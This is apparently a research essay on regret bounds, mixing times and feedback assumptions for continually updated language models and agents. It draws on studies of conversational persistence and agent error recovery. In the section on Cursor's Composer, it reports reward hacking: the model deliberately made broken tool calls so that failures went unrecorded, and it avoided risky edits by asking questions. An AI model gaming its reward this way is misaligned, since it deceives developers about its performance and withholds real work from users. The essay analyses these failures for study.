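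An approval step makes a harmful action less likely to take effect. If a reviewer stops 99% of harmful edits, a hasty edit leads to Tangled with probability 0.01 instead of 1. But the agent can still fall into the trap. If it attempts one harmful edit per 100 tasks, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the reviewer in 10,000 tasks.

Requiring approval is like asking a mentor, except that a fixed rule such as "ask before deleting anything" determines when the agent asks. The agent doesn't have to recognise unfamiliar situations, but whoever writes the rule has to foresee every kind of dangerous action.

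A sandbox removes transitions from the model. If the operating system gives the agent no access to the live files, no policy can delete them. An instruction to leave those files alone changes the agent's policy but not the dynamics, so deletion remains possible. The sandbox also prevents useful work on the live files. Regret doesn't include the value of that missed work, because the comparator is confined to the same sandbox.

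## Do conversations and agent tasks forget their past fast enough?

Measurements suggest that some behaviors of a language model, such as refusing requests, fade within a few turns. Errors in agent tasks often last much longer, and many runs never recover from their first mistake. Such measurements can show that a process forgets slowly, but not that it forgets fast enough for MDP-E, the algorithm that runs an expert algorithm in every state. This is because the theorem for MDP-E assumes that the full state forgets its past quickly under every policy.

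Even if the influence of the past faded by a factor of 2.7 every ten replies, the 2009 bound would guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 only after about 92 billion consecutive replies.

### How long does a habit last in a conversation?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how hallucination (stating something false), refusal and sycophancy (letting the user's stated opinion sway the answer) carry over from one reply to the next. They used two datasets for each behaviour and generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset pair, with similar questions following one another. The main results are averages over three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

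Each reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't, which gives a process with two states. On the Do-Not-Answer dataset, for example, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after an answer. The difference, $\lambda=0.59$, measures how much the last reply affects the next one. If nothing else about the past matters, the difference shrinks to $\lambda^k$ after $k$ turns. The first column below comes from the paper, and the other two follow from it.

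| Behaviour and dataset | $\lambda$ | Turns to fade by a factor of 2.7 | Turns until the difference is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 0.14 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 0.33 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 1.9 | 9 |

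*Old Habits Die Hard* reports slower convergence overall than these averages imply, with most combinations of model and dataset coming within 0.01 of their long-run behaviour only after ten rounds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had values of $\lambda$ between about 0 and 0.4 for hallucination and sycophancy. The experiment left out refusal for these two models because their providers filter some requests before they reach the model.

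Some of this persistence comes from the order of the questions. If a model refuses to discuss weapons and the next question is also about weapons, it will probably refuse again even if it has forgotten the first question. When the questions were in random order, $\lambda$ for refusal fell to 0.09 on SORRY-Bench and 0.04 on Do-Not-Answer. In another test, Llama answered the same question after different previous replies, and $\lambda$ was between 0.03 and 0.20 across the six datasets. The model's last reply therefore affects its next one, but less than the table suggests.

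In this experiment, the next question came from a list regardless of what the model had said, so the figures leave out any effect of earlier replies that persists through the user's reactions. A real user might, for example, rephrase a request after a refusal or give up.

### Conversations between models

Two copies of a model that talk to each other do react. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave the copies opposing personas and had them discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. The two states are agreement and disagreement. If $a$ is the chance of going from agreement to disagreement in one round and $b$ the chance of the reverse, a pair that starts out disagreeing agrees after $t$ rounds with probability

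$$p(t)=\frac{b}{a+b}\big(1-\lambda^t\big),\qquad \lambda=1-a-b.$$

Across three open models and five datasets, this formula's predictions differed from the observed agreement rate by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a constant rate. Letting the next state depend on the last two rounds instead of one reduced the error only to about 6 points.

Each copy of Ministral changed its position 2.48 times per conversation on average, and each copy of Gemma only 0.26 times. A pair of Gemmas therefore switched between agreement and disagreement at most about once in 17 rounds. If switches were equally likely in both directions, $\lambda$ would be at least 0.88, and the influence of the starting state would take eight rounds or more to fade by a factor of 2.7. This rough estimate is about four times the longest fading time in the question-answering experiment.

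In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each response into a list of numbers and subtracted the average for each topic, which removed the average differences between topics. When a model debated itself, its last responses fell into a region characteristic of that model, and repeated runs came back to the same region. The style of the conversations therefore converged, which looks like forgetting, but a debate about one topic didn't turn into a debate about another.

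A process can also forget its start quickly and end up in a bad state. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, gave models a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. Each answer became the next prompt. In 20,000 attempts, GPT-5 nano produced 645 different words, and 630 of them were mutually reachable, meaning a chain of observed steps led from any one to any other. The other 15 each appeared once and never served as a prompt.

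Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five valid words. From PERSONAL it went to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 attempts, and about 98% of its attempts from ATTITUDE failed. The starting word soon stopped mattering because the model got stuck. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE, and a chain that strictly alternates between two states never mixes.

A process is communicating if every state can be reached from every other, but this doesn't determine how quickly the process forgets its past. The word task also shows the model only the latest word, which removes most of the memory that a real conversation would have.

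### Why these figures are lower bounds

A measured $\lambda$ does give a limit on the mixing time $\tau$. Consider the full state of the conversation at every turn where the model has just refused, and at every turn where it has just answered. These give two distributions over states, $d$ and $d'$, with no state in common, so $\|d-d'\|_1=2$. One turn later, the chance of a refusal differs by $\lambda$, so the two distributions over full states must still differ by at least $2\lambda$. By the definition of $\tau$, the difference can be at most $2e^{-1/\tau}$, and therefore

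$$\tau\;\ge\;\frac{-1}{\ln\lambda}.$$

For refusals on Do-Not-Answer, $\tau$ is at least 1.9 turns. This argument gives no upper limit, because two conversations can look identical in one respect and differ in others that matter later.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* gives an example of such a hidden difference. A simple classifier detected agreement from the models' internal activations. For at least three rounds after a model switched to agreeing, its activations still differed from those of models that had agreed from the start, although the gap shrank. The two-state process treats new and established agreement as the same state.

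If the state is the whole text of the conversation, no finite $\tau$ exists. Text only accumulates, so two conversations with different first messages can never reach the same state, but the one-step test for mixing requires any two states to share a possible next state. To get a finite $\tau$, a modeller would have to leave out the parts of the text that no longer matter and show that the rest is enough to predict what happens next. This may be possible, since *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites a finding that one can sometimes remove all of an assistant's earlier replies without making the conversation worse.

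The requirement that every policy mixes is just as hard to meet. A policy that begins each reply with the first word of its previous reply preserves that word forever. Persistence varies even among the policies that training produces. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed 72 critical mistakes and found that a standard training method raised the chance of recovery for 20 of them, lowered it for 4 and left 48 unchanged. A measurement of persistence made before an update may therefore be wrong after it, which is a problem because the argument for safe deployment depends on frequent updates.

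Random resets avoid both problems. Suppose that after each reply, whatever the assistant has written, the user has a 9.5% chance of opening a new chat with no memory of the old one. Then $\tau$ is at most about 10 replies for every policy, however long the text is.

### Do models recover from a wrong turn?

An early mistake stays in the text of a conversation and can mislead the model later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared tasks specified in one message with the same tasks spread over several. Spreading them out lowered the performance of 15 models by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early, and then relied on their first answer.

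Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a misunderstanding of what the user wants rather than a lack of ability. They found that addressing the misunderstanding reduced the drop considerably. The mixing time depends less on why the drop occurs than on whether the misunderstanding lasts.

Two other experiments deliberately put errors into the text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) changed the share of wrong answers in a model's history and found that more past errors led to more errors later. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found the effect in 11 reasoning models after showing them a failed attempt at the same problem. The effect was weaker in frontier models than in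 small ones. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong generally didn't stop them from making similar errors.

These results conflict on whether reasoning solves the problem, perhaps because the tasks differ. The errors in the first experiment were answers to earlier steps, while those in the second formed a complete argument about the current problem, which a model is more likely to follow. Both experiments compare the same model with and without errors in its history, so they are better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones than a count of how often errors follow one another.

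### Recovery in long agent runs

Agents also leave mistakes in files and databases. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They had a label for every step in the first two areas, so we can calculate $\lambda$ for those as before.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
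|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of an error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| $\lambda$ | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Steps to fade by a factor of 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Average steps per run | 28 | 33 |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found a much weaker link between errors in consecutive steps of written reasoning. The chance of an error was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

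The label of the last step isn't the whole state. If it were, the influence of a mistake would almost vanish within ten steps, but 69.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake failed to solve the task. Among failed runs in the two areas, 84.1% ended with a step that looked correct. An agent can spoil its workspace and then take a series of correct steps, and the labels of those steps don't show that the workspace is still spoiled.

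The 69.5% overstates the effect of the mistake itself, since a hard task makes both mistakes and failure more likely. Recovery also depends heavily on feedback. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests revealed the error, while computer-use agents did so only 19% of the time. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a persistent simulated world, similarly found that most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment reported but tended to overlook details that no error message pointed out.

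Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, followed individual errors and recorded when the agent resolved them without help.

| Agents and tasks | Share of errors resolved | Typical or maximum time |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks, three models | 54.8% | Median 2 steps, longest 78 |
| Web tasks, GPT-5 | 32.8% | Median 3 steps, longest 48 |

The mixing time depends on the errors that take longest to fix, so the long tail matters more than the median. If every desktop error had the same chance of being resolved at each step, a median of two steps would imply a chance of about 29%. Fewer than one error in a hundred billion would then last 78 steps, yet Duan and colleagues saw one among 600 resolved errors. Agents must therefore fix some errors at once and others slowly or never.

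Newer models resolve more of their errors. On the same desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.8%. But partial recovery seems to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they resolved all their errors, 18.0% when they resolved only some, and 20.6% when they resolved none.

Recovery is rarer in some other settings. In *GTAGym* (2026), agents playing video games recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (31.7%) within ten decisions. If the chance of recovery were the same at every decision, it would be about 3.7% per decision, and more than a third of errors would remain after 26 decisions. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps and repaired every error in 14.2% of the runs with errors.

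*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or becomes clean again with probability $r$. With these illustrative numbers, raising the recovery probability $r$ from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the average time before a clean run fails from about 87 steps to about 390.

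Looking further ahead than the next step could give a better measure of persistence. *ReCAPA* (2026) proposes comparing the chance of an error $k$ steps after a mistake with the chance without one, for several values of $k$. If the difference falls by the same factor at every step, a simple two-state process may be an adequate model. If it levels off above zero, something in the workspace is preserving the mistake's effects.

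### Deleting the transcript is not a reset

Many systems shorten or tidy an agent's history during a long task. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps when an error remains in the environment. They stopped agents at 319 points after a wrong value had been saved, edited the history in different ways, and let another model continue with the environment unchanged.

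With the history unchanged, the new model got 50% of its next few targets right. Adding a note that explained the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. The model got only 44% right when the history falsely showed the agent saving the correct value, which supplied the right answer but also made the work look finished.

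In Markov decision process terms, the state includes both the history and the environment, so a clean transcript with damaged files is a different state from a clean start. A reset therefore has to restore the files as well as clear the transcript. In this experiment, a clean transcript with damaged files was worse than a transcript that accurately recorded the damage.

Memory across sessions causes the opposite problem, because old notes remain. Duan and colleagues mention that stored experiences can carry earlier errors into later tasks. Their measurements, like the others here, cover only single conversations or runs, so they don't show how long a wrong note would last. If a user deletes or corrects a wrong note in 2% of sessions, and a session averages ten replies, the note lasts for 500 replies on average, far longer than any of the fading times above.

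### How many replies does the bound need?

For a guaranteed average regret of at most 0.1, the leading term of the 2009 bound for MDP-E requires $T\ge1600\,\tau^4\ln|A|$. Suppose that each action is a reply of 500 tokens and that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are $100{,}000^{500}$ possible replies, but only the logarithm matters:

$$\ln|A|=500\ln 100{,}000\approx5{,}756.$$

With $\tau=10$ replies, as in the example of users who open new chats, this gives

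$$T\;\ge\;1600\times10^4\times5{,}756\;\approx\;9.2\times10^{10}.$$

The table compares this with other values of $\tau$ and with the corrected bound of Neu and colleagues.

| $\tau$ in replies | Where the value comes from | 2009 bound, leading term | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Lower limit from refusals | 120 million | 180 million |
| 10 | A 9.5% chance of a new chat after each reply | 92 billion | 7 billion |
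| 26 | Recovery in video games, if constant | 4.2 trillion | 96 billion |

The first row is too optimistic because it treats a lower limit on $\tau$ as the real value. For $\tau=1.9$, the corrected bound is larger than the 2009 bound because the 2009 column leaves out the smaller terms.

We could also treat each token as an action. Then $\ln|A|$ is only 11.5, but ten replies are 5,000 tokens, so $\tau=5{,}000$ and

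$$T\;\ge\;1600\times5{,}000^4\times11.5\;\approx\;1.2\times10^{19}\text{ tokens},$$

or about $2.3\times10^{16}$ replies. This is 250,000 times as many as before. The smaller action set saves a factor of 500, and measuring $T$ in tokens saves another 500 when we convert back to replies, but the fourth power of $\tau$ costs a factor of $500^4$.

The guarantee would also be meaningless if users judged only the finished reply. A loss of at most 1 per 500-token reply averages at most 0.002 per token, so any policy would keep regret below 0.1 per token. Guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.1 per reply means keeping regret to at most 0.0002 per token, which raises the requirement to about $2.9\times10^{24}$ tokens.

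### Parallel conversations are not one long stream

According to OpenAI, people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At one reply per message, ChatGPT would produce 92 billion replies in about five weeks.

But $T$ in the theorem is the number of consecutive steps in a single process, where each action helps determine the next state. At one reply per minute, a conversation would take about 175,000 years to reach that length.

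Running many conversations at once doesn't shorten this time in the worst case. Suppose a million conversations run under the same policy, and an adversary gives them all the same losses in each round. Every user might want short answers in one round and long ones in the next, for example. The learner then learns no more about the coming losses than it would from one conversation. After 100 rounds it has written 100 million replies, but the number of steps in the theorem is still 100.

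We could instead put all the replies in one sequence, in the order the service writes them. The state would then have to describe all million conversations, and each step would change only one of them. A conversation that takes ten of its own replies to forget its past would take about ten million steps of the combined sequence. With $\tau$ a million times larger, the required number of replies grows by a factor of $10^{24}$, to about $9\times10^{34}$.

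Parallel conversations help if users come from a stable population, because a million conversations give a much better estimate of typical reactions than one does. But the theorem doesn't assume a stable population.

### What would make the figure useful

Resetting more often reduces $\tau$, and giving the learner fewer actions to choose from reduces $\ln|A|$. For example, if a fixed model proposed 100 replies at each turn and the learner chose among them, $\ln|A|$ would fall from 5,756 to 4.6. The table uses the corrected bound and the same limit of 0.1 on average regret.

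| Arrangement | Consecutive replies needed |
|---|---|
| Any reply of 500 tokens, $\tau=10$ | 7 billion |
| Any reply, with a fresh start after half of all replies ($\tau\approx1.4$) | 120 million |
| One of 100 proposed replies, $\tau=10$ | 5.6 million |
| One of 100 proposed replies, with a fresh start after half of all replies | 97,000 |

At one reply per minute, 97,000 replies take a little over two months, which is realistic for a single agent that works without a break. Both changes have drawbacks. An agent that starts afresh after every second reply can't do long tasks. If the learner can choose only among 100 proposals, the comparator is limited to the same 100, so the regret may be low even if all of them are bad.

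A sharper analysis could also help, but existing improvements don't always suit text. The bound of Rivera Cardoso and colleagues depends less on $\tau$ but includes $\ln|S|$, the logarithm of the number of states. If the state is a text of 5,000 tokens, $\ln|S|$ is about 58,000. With a constant of 1 and $\tau=10$, their bound requires about 38 billion replies, more than the corrected bound for MDP-E.

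If someone could prove a bound of $\sqrt{\tau T\ln|A|}$ with no factor for the number of states, 5.8 million replies would be enough to bring regret down to 0.1 per step for $\tau=10$, even with every possible reply allowed. Better proofs couldn't reduce that number much further, because even without any states the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln|A|}$. With a constant of 1, reaching 0.1 per step would then take about 580,000 replies, or about 460 if the choice is limited to 100 proposed replies.

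## Does deployment supply the feedback and updates that the theorems assume?

Deployment supplies only some of the feedback and updates that the theorems assume. The theorems require losses that don't depend on the learner's past actions. The learner must also see at least the loss of each action it takes, soon afterwards, and be free to change its policy after every step or session. The closest match in practice is a coding model that Cursor, the maker of a code editor, can retrain on users' reactions as often as every five hours. But training still led this model towards actions whose failures nobody recorded.

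A developer who only has to choose among a few finished models can get a useful guarantee much sooner, after a few thousand rounds. But the developer must know how each model would have done if it had been in use from the start.

### Seeing only the loss of the action taken

The 2020 survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* notes that most algorithms with sublinear regret for online MDPs assume an oblivious adversary that controls only the losses. The algorithms differ in whether the learner knows the dynamics and how many of the losses it sees.

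The calculations for conversations in the previous section used MDP-E, which requires the loss of every possible reply. A chat service receives at most a user's reaction to the reply it sent, which is bandit feedback. In 2010, Neu and colleagues proved the first explicit regret bound for a continuing process with this feedback, which was of order $T^{2/3}$. In the journal version, they analysed a slightly modified version of the algorithm more closely and reduced the bound to order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms.

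The algorithm, MDP-EXP3, works like MDP-E but estimates the losses as O-REPS does with bandit feedback, dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. Without resets, the probability of being in a state depends on everything that happened earlier. The learner therefore uses the known dynamics to calculate this probability from its state $N\approx\tau\ln T$ steps earlier. It ignores the feedback from the latest $N$ steps when it chooses its policy, to keep the calculation correct.

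If some state is very unlikely, dividing by its probability produces wildly varying estimates. The theorem therefore assumes that every policy spends at least a share $\beta>0$ of its time in every state in the long run. For large enough $T$, the regret is then at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\tau^3\,T\,|A|\ln|A|\,\ln T}{\beta}}+C'\tau^2\ln T,$$

where $C$ and $C'$ are constants. Compared with full information, the main changes are a factor of $|A|$ and the division by $\beta$.

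The Clean/Tangled repository fails the new condition even with random resets, because "always careful" spends no time in Tangled in the long run. In any process $\beta$ is at most $1/|S|$, which is 1/1,024 for the repository with ten files. With that value, a constant of 1 and the same 2% chance of a reset after each task, reaching an average regret of 0.1 would take about 460 billion tasks, compared with 74 million under full information.

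For free text, the factor $|A|$ alone makes the bound useless, because there are $10^{2500}$ possible replies of 500 tokens and the bound now contains that number instead of its natural logarithm, 5,756.

### Session totals and preferences

Users often judge a whole session, for example by whether the finished program works. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees only the total loss of each session. Its examples include a course of medical treatment followed by one outcome, and a curriculum followed by one test score. With known dynamics, the regret still grows like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ sessions, and a matching lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible. But if each step can have a loss of up to 1, the regret is larger by a factor of $H$, the session length, than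 when the learner sees each step's loss.

Other systems learn from preferences, such as which of two answers a user picks. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) studies a learner that offers two options at every step and observes only which one wins. An option's loss depends on how often it would lose to a randomly chosen alternative. Estimating this requires comparing random pairs, so the learner must sometimes offer options that already appear bad. The regret is of order $K^{2/3}$, and no algorithm can do better. The pair on offer also affects the next state, so an informative comparison can increase the learner's losses for the rest of the session. This increases the regret by a factor of $H^{1/3}$.

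The table applies these results to the Clean/Tangled repository, with known dynamics and sessions of 50 tasks. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the first two figures are lower than the 555 and 2,218 sessions calculated earlier for O-REPS.

| What the learner sees | Regret grows like | Sessions needed for 0.1 per task |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of every action in every state | $H\sqrt K$ | 100 |
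| The loss of each action it takes | $\sqrt{H\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert K}$ | 400 |
| Which of two options wins at each step | $(H^3\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ | 200,000 |
| The total loss of each session | $\sqrt{H^3\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert K}$ | 1 million |

Preference feedback needs fewer sessions than session-total feedback here only because the target is loose. With a stricter target of 0.01 per task, preference feedback would need 200 million sessions and session-total feedback would need 100 million.

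All these figures are for the worst sequence of losses. If each session's losses come from one fixed distribution and the dynamics are known, the regret of Ito and colleagues' algorithms grows only like $\ln K$, and the algorithms require no advance information about which case applies. Ordinary users may be closer to the fixed distribution than to the worst case, but a guarantee that relies on a fixed distribution no longer covers unforeseen changes.

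### Late feedback

A verdict can also arrive late. If the feedback on each session arrives $d$ sessions later, the total delay over $K$ sessions is $dK$. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that delays add a term of order $H^3\sqrt{dK}$ to the regret when the dynamics are unknown, while the known lower bound is of order $H\sqrt{dK}$. (The latency $k$ in Christiano's low-stakes bound multiplies the whole bound, whereas $d$ appears under a square root.)

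A busy service may start 10,000 sessions before it uses the feedback from the first. With that delay, 50 tasks per session and a constant of 1, the lower bound implies that reaching an average regret of 0.1 per task takes at least a million sessions. The upper bound guarantees that level only after about $6\times10^{12}$ sessions.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding model is called Composer. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrains it on real use. One cycle takes about five hours:

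1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights to increase the reward.
4. Engineers run the new version on a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to simulate the users. Developers usually train coding models in artificial environments, and Jackson and colleagues say the computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. Because the cycle is short, almost all the training data also come from the version that Cursor is updating. This matters for the estimates described above because they divide by the probability that the acting policy took the action.

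In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These figures support the claim that the loop improves the model, but they don't measure regret, because they compare one version with another rather than with the best fixed policy in hindsight, which nobody has identified.

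The loop meets the theorems' requirement for prompt feedback fairly well. Users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, although their feedback can't improve the model until the next version. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours without supervision, which would make feedback rarer, but each judgment would cover a complete piece of work. In the theory's terms, Cursor would move towards feedback on session totals, where the regret can be $H$ times as large.

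The requirement that losses be independent of the learner fits deployment less well. Users may react to the model's earlier behaviour, and Cursor's engineers deliberately react to it when they change the reward to stop something the model has learned. The usual regret doesn't measure the effect of these reactions, as in the example of the user who became permanently stricter.

### Two failures and the assumptions they broke

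Composer uses tools, for example to read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw away training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then began making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because those calls never led to a negative reward.

Discarding examples with broken calls violated the assumption that the learner always observes the loss of the action it took. Suppose an honest attempt at some type of task fails 80% of the time, for an average loss of 0.8, while a broken call always fails, for a loss of 1. If the developers discard the broken calls, an algorithm that sets unobserved losses to zero will estimate their loss as 0 and learn to make them more often. Over 1,000 such tasks, always making a broken call would have a recorded loss of 0 but a true loss of 1,000, which is 200 more than the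 expected loss of honest attempts. This bias arose because the model's own action determined whether its loss was recorded, whereas random gaps in the data would only have slowed learning. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never favoured going back to editing. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor's engineers had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

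Here the learner may well have seen every loss that the theorems require, but the recorded loss did not measure what the developers care about. If a risky edit has an average recorded loss of 0.3 and a question has a loss of 0, the best fixed policy on those tasks is to always ask questions. A learner with low regret will come to do the same, and a better regret bound would only make it do so sooner.

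Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who are trying to finish their work complain, and their complaints in effect serve as bug reports. This is plausible for failures that users or engineers notice, but a hidden security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and an edit that contains one would count as a success for as long as it stayed in the code.

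### How often does a deployed model change?

Even Cursor doesn't rely only on the five-hour loop. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a named release that the company trained in two phases, first on a large body of text and then by reinforcement learning. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, training started from Kimi K2.5, an open model, and the second phase closely imitated the real Cursor environment.

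Other leading developers also announce named versions. The frequency of updates matters, but a name doesn't show whether the weights behind it change between announcements.

Suppose users want either long or short explanations, and their requests don't reveal which. A reply of the wrong length has a loss of 1. After each update, a fair coin decides what all users will want until the next one. Any learner has an expected loss of 0.5 per reply, while whichever fixed length turns out better has a lower average loss by chance. With six releases a year, the expected regret after one year is about 0.16 per reply. With an update every five hours, or 1,752 a year, it is about 0.01. The number of replies between updates doesn't change these figures, because all of those replies come from the same policy.

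A model can also adapt within a conversation without changing its weights, for instance when a user asks for shorter answers. In the theory, this is part of a fixed policy that responds to the state. Such adaptation helps with preferences that the user states or the text reveals, but it cannot correct a fault that does not show up in any conversation.

### Choosing among finished models

A developer could leave the weights unchanged and let an algorithm choose among several finished versions of the model. Kim and colleagues analyse this case in their November 2026 paper, which also supplied the persistent workspace used as the first example of a deployment. Before each round, such as a coding task, the learner picks one of the *configurations* that the developers prepared in advance. Each configuration combines a prompt with a set of model weights, for example the original weights plus an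 adapter, a small trained addition to them.

The comparator is the best fixed configuration, judged on its own history. The learner may have access to only some configurations, such as those with the original weights. Let

- $L$ be the learner's actual total loss,
- $L^{\text{own}}$ be the total loss if each choice had met the state that the same configuration would have produced by then, had it been in use from the start,
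- $V$ be the total loss of the best fixed configuration available to the learner, and
- $V^*$ be that of the best fixed configuration of all.

Then

$$L-V^*\;=\;\underbrace{(L^{\text{own}}-V)}_{\text{selection}}\;+\;\underbrace{(V-V^*)}_{\text{restriction}}\;+\;\underbrace{(L-L^{\text{own}})}_{\text{state effect}}.$$

Unlike the restriction term, the state effect can be negative, because an earlier configuration may lead to a better state than the current one would have.

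The Clean/Tangled repository with $p=0$ shows why the split is useful, because checking only whether the learner picked good configurations would miss all of its loss. Of the two configurations, the learner uses "always hasty" on the first task and "always careful" on the other 999. The hasty configuration has no loss on its first task, and the careful one never has any loss on its own history, so the selection term is zero. The learner's actual loss is 999, all of it from the state effect.

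If states can persist forever, no algorithm solves this. Kim and colleagues prove that every learner that doesn't know the dynamics at the start has expected regret of at least $(T-1)/2$ in some process with two configurations. The reason is the same as for permanent mistakes in general.

### A useful bound when influence ends

The positive result assumes that choices made more than $m$ rounds ago don't affect the current loss. It also assumes that after every round the learner finds out what loss each configuration would have incurred if it had been used all along, and that the loss functions don't depend on the learner's random choices.

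The learner gives each configuration a weight that falls with its own-history losses, as in an ordinary expert algorithm. The difference is that it rarely switches. After a round in which the current configuration had an own-history loss of $d$, the learner keeps it with probability $e^{-\eta d}$ and otherwise draws a new one according to the weights. The expected number of switches is at most $\eta(T-1)$. Each switch can affect at most $m$ rounds, since by then the old configuration no longer matters. With $n$ configurations, the regret is therefore at most

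$$\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\eta\left[\frac T8+m(T-1)\right].$$

The best choice of $\eta$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt{(1+m)T\ln n}$.

For $n=24$ and $m=4$, the values in one of the paper's experiments, this guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after about 5,200 rounds. That is far fewer rounds than for MDP-E, because the learner chooses among 24 options instead of all possible replies and because influence stops completely after four rounds.

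This feedback is hard to obtain, because finding out what a configuration would have lost on its own history requires running it from the start in a separate copy of the world, including users who respond to it. Kim and colleagues also analyse two weaker kinds of feedback. In one, a separate evaluator tests a single configuration after each round. In the other, the learner sees only the loss it incurs, so it keeps each configuration for a block of rounds to let the previous one's influence fade. The last column follows from their bounds for the same $n$ and $m$.

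| What the learner sees after each round | Regret grows like | Rounds needed for 0.1 per round |
|---|---|---|
| The own-history loss of all 24 configurations | $\sqrt T$ | 5,200 |
| The own-history loss of one configuration | $\sqrt T$ | 20,000 |
| Only the loss it incurs | $T^{2/3}$ | 4.1 million |

Only the third row resembles an ordinary deployment. Its bound also requires the influence of past actions to end after $m$ rounds throughout the system, including in the users' choice of tasks, so clearing a model's memory isn't enough.

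A learner that rarely switches is also easy to predict. Suppose there are two configurations, and an opponent always gives a loss of 1 to whichever one the learner used last and 0 to the other. Over 1,000 rounds with ten switches, the learner incurs a total loss of 989, while the better fixed configuration incurs at most 499.5 on the same losses. The bound therefore needs losses set independently of the learner's choices. An attacker who studies the current version of a model and exploits it until the next update acts much like this opponent.

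### Database queries as a test

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on two benchmarks that involve turning plain English questions into database queries. They combined six prompts with four sets of weights, the original ones and three adapters, to get 24 configurations. They trained three separate sets of adapters, and most results are averages over the three sets.

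Spider has 1,034 separate questions, so there is no state effect. The best of the 24 configurations failed on 299.7 questions on average, and the best of the six prompts with the original weights failed on 351. A learner that could choose only among those six prompts failed on 359.9 questions, compared with 315.0 for one that could use all 24 configurations. Its selection regret was still lower, at 8.9 failures compared with 15.4, because it had fewer and weaker options.

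The extra options need not combine prompts and weights. When each learner had only four configurations, a learner that kept the prompt fixed and varied the weights did about as well as one that varied both.

Online learning also did worse than a simpler method. The experimenters picked one configuration using separate development questions and never changed it. It failed on 309.3 questions, while the learner with all 24 configurations failed on 315.0. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice, and it shows that a good test before release can help more than learning afterwards when conditions are stable.

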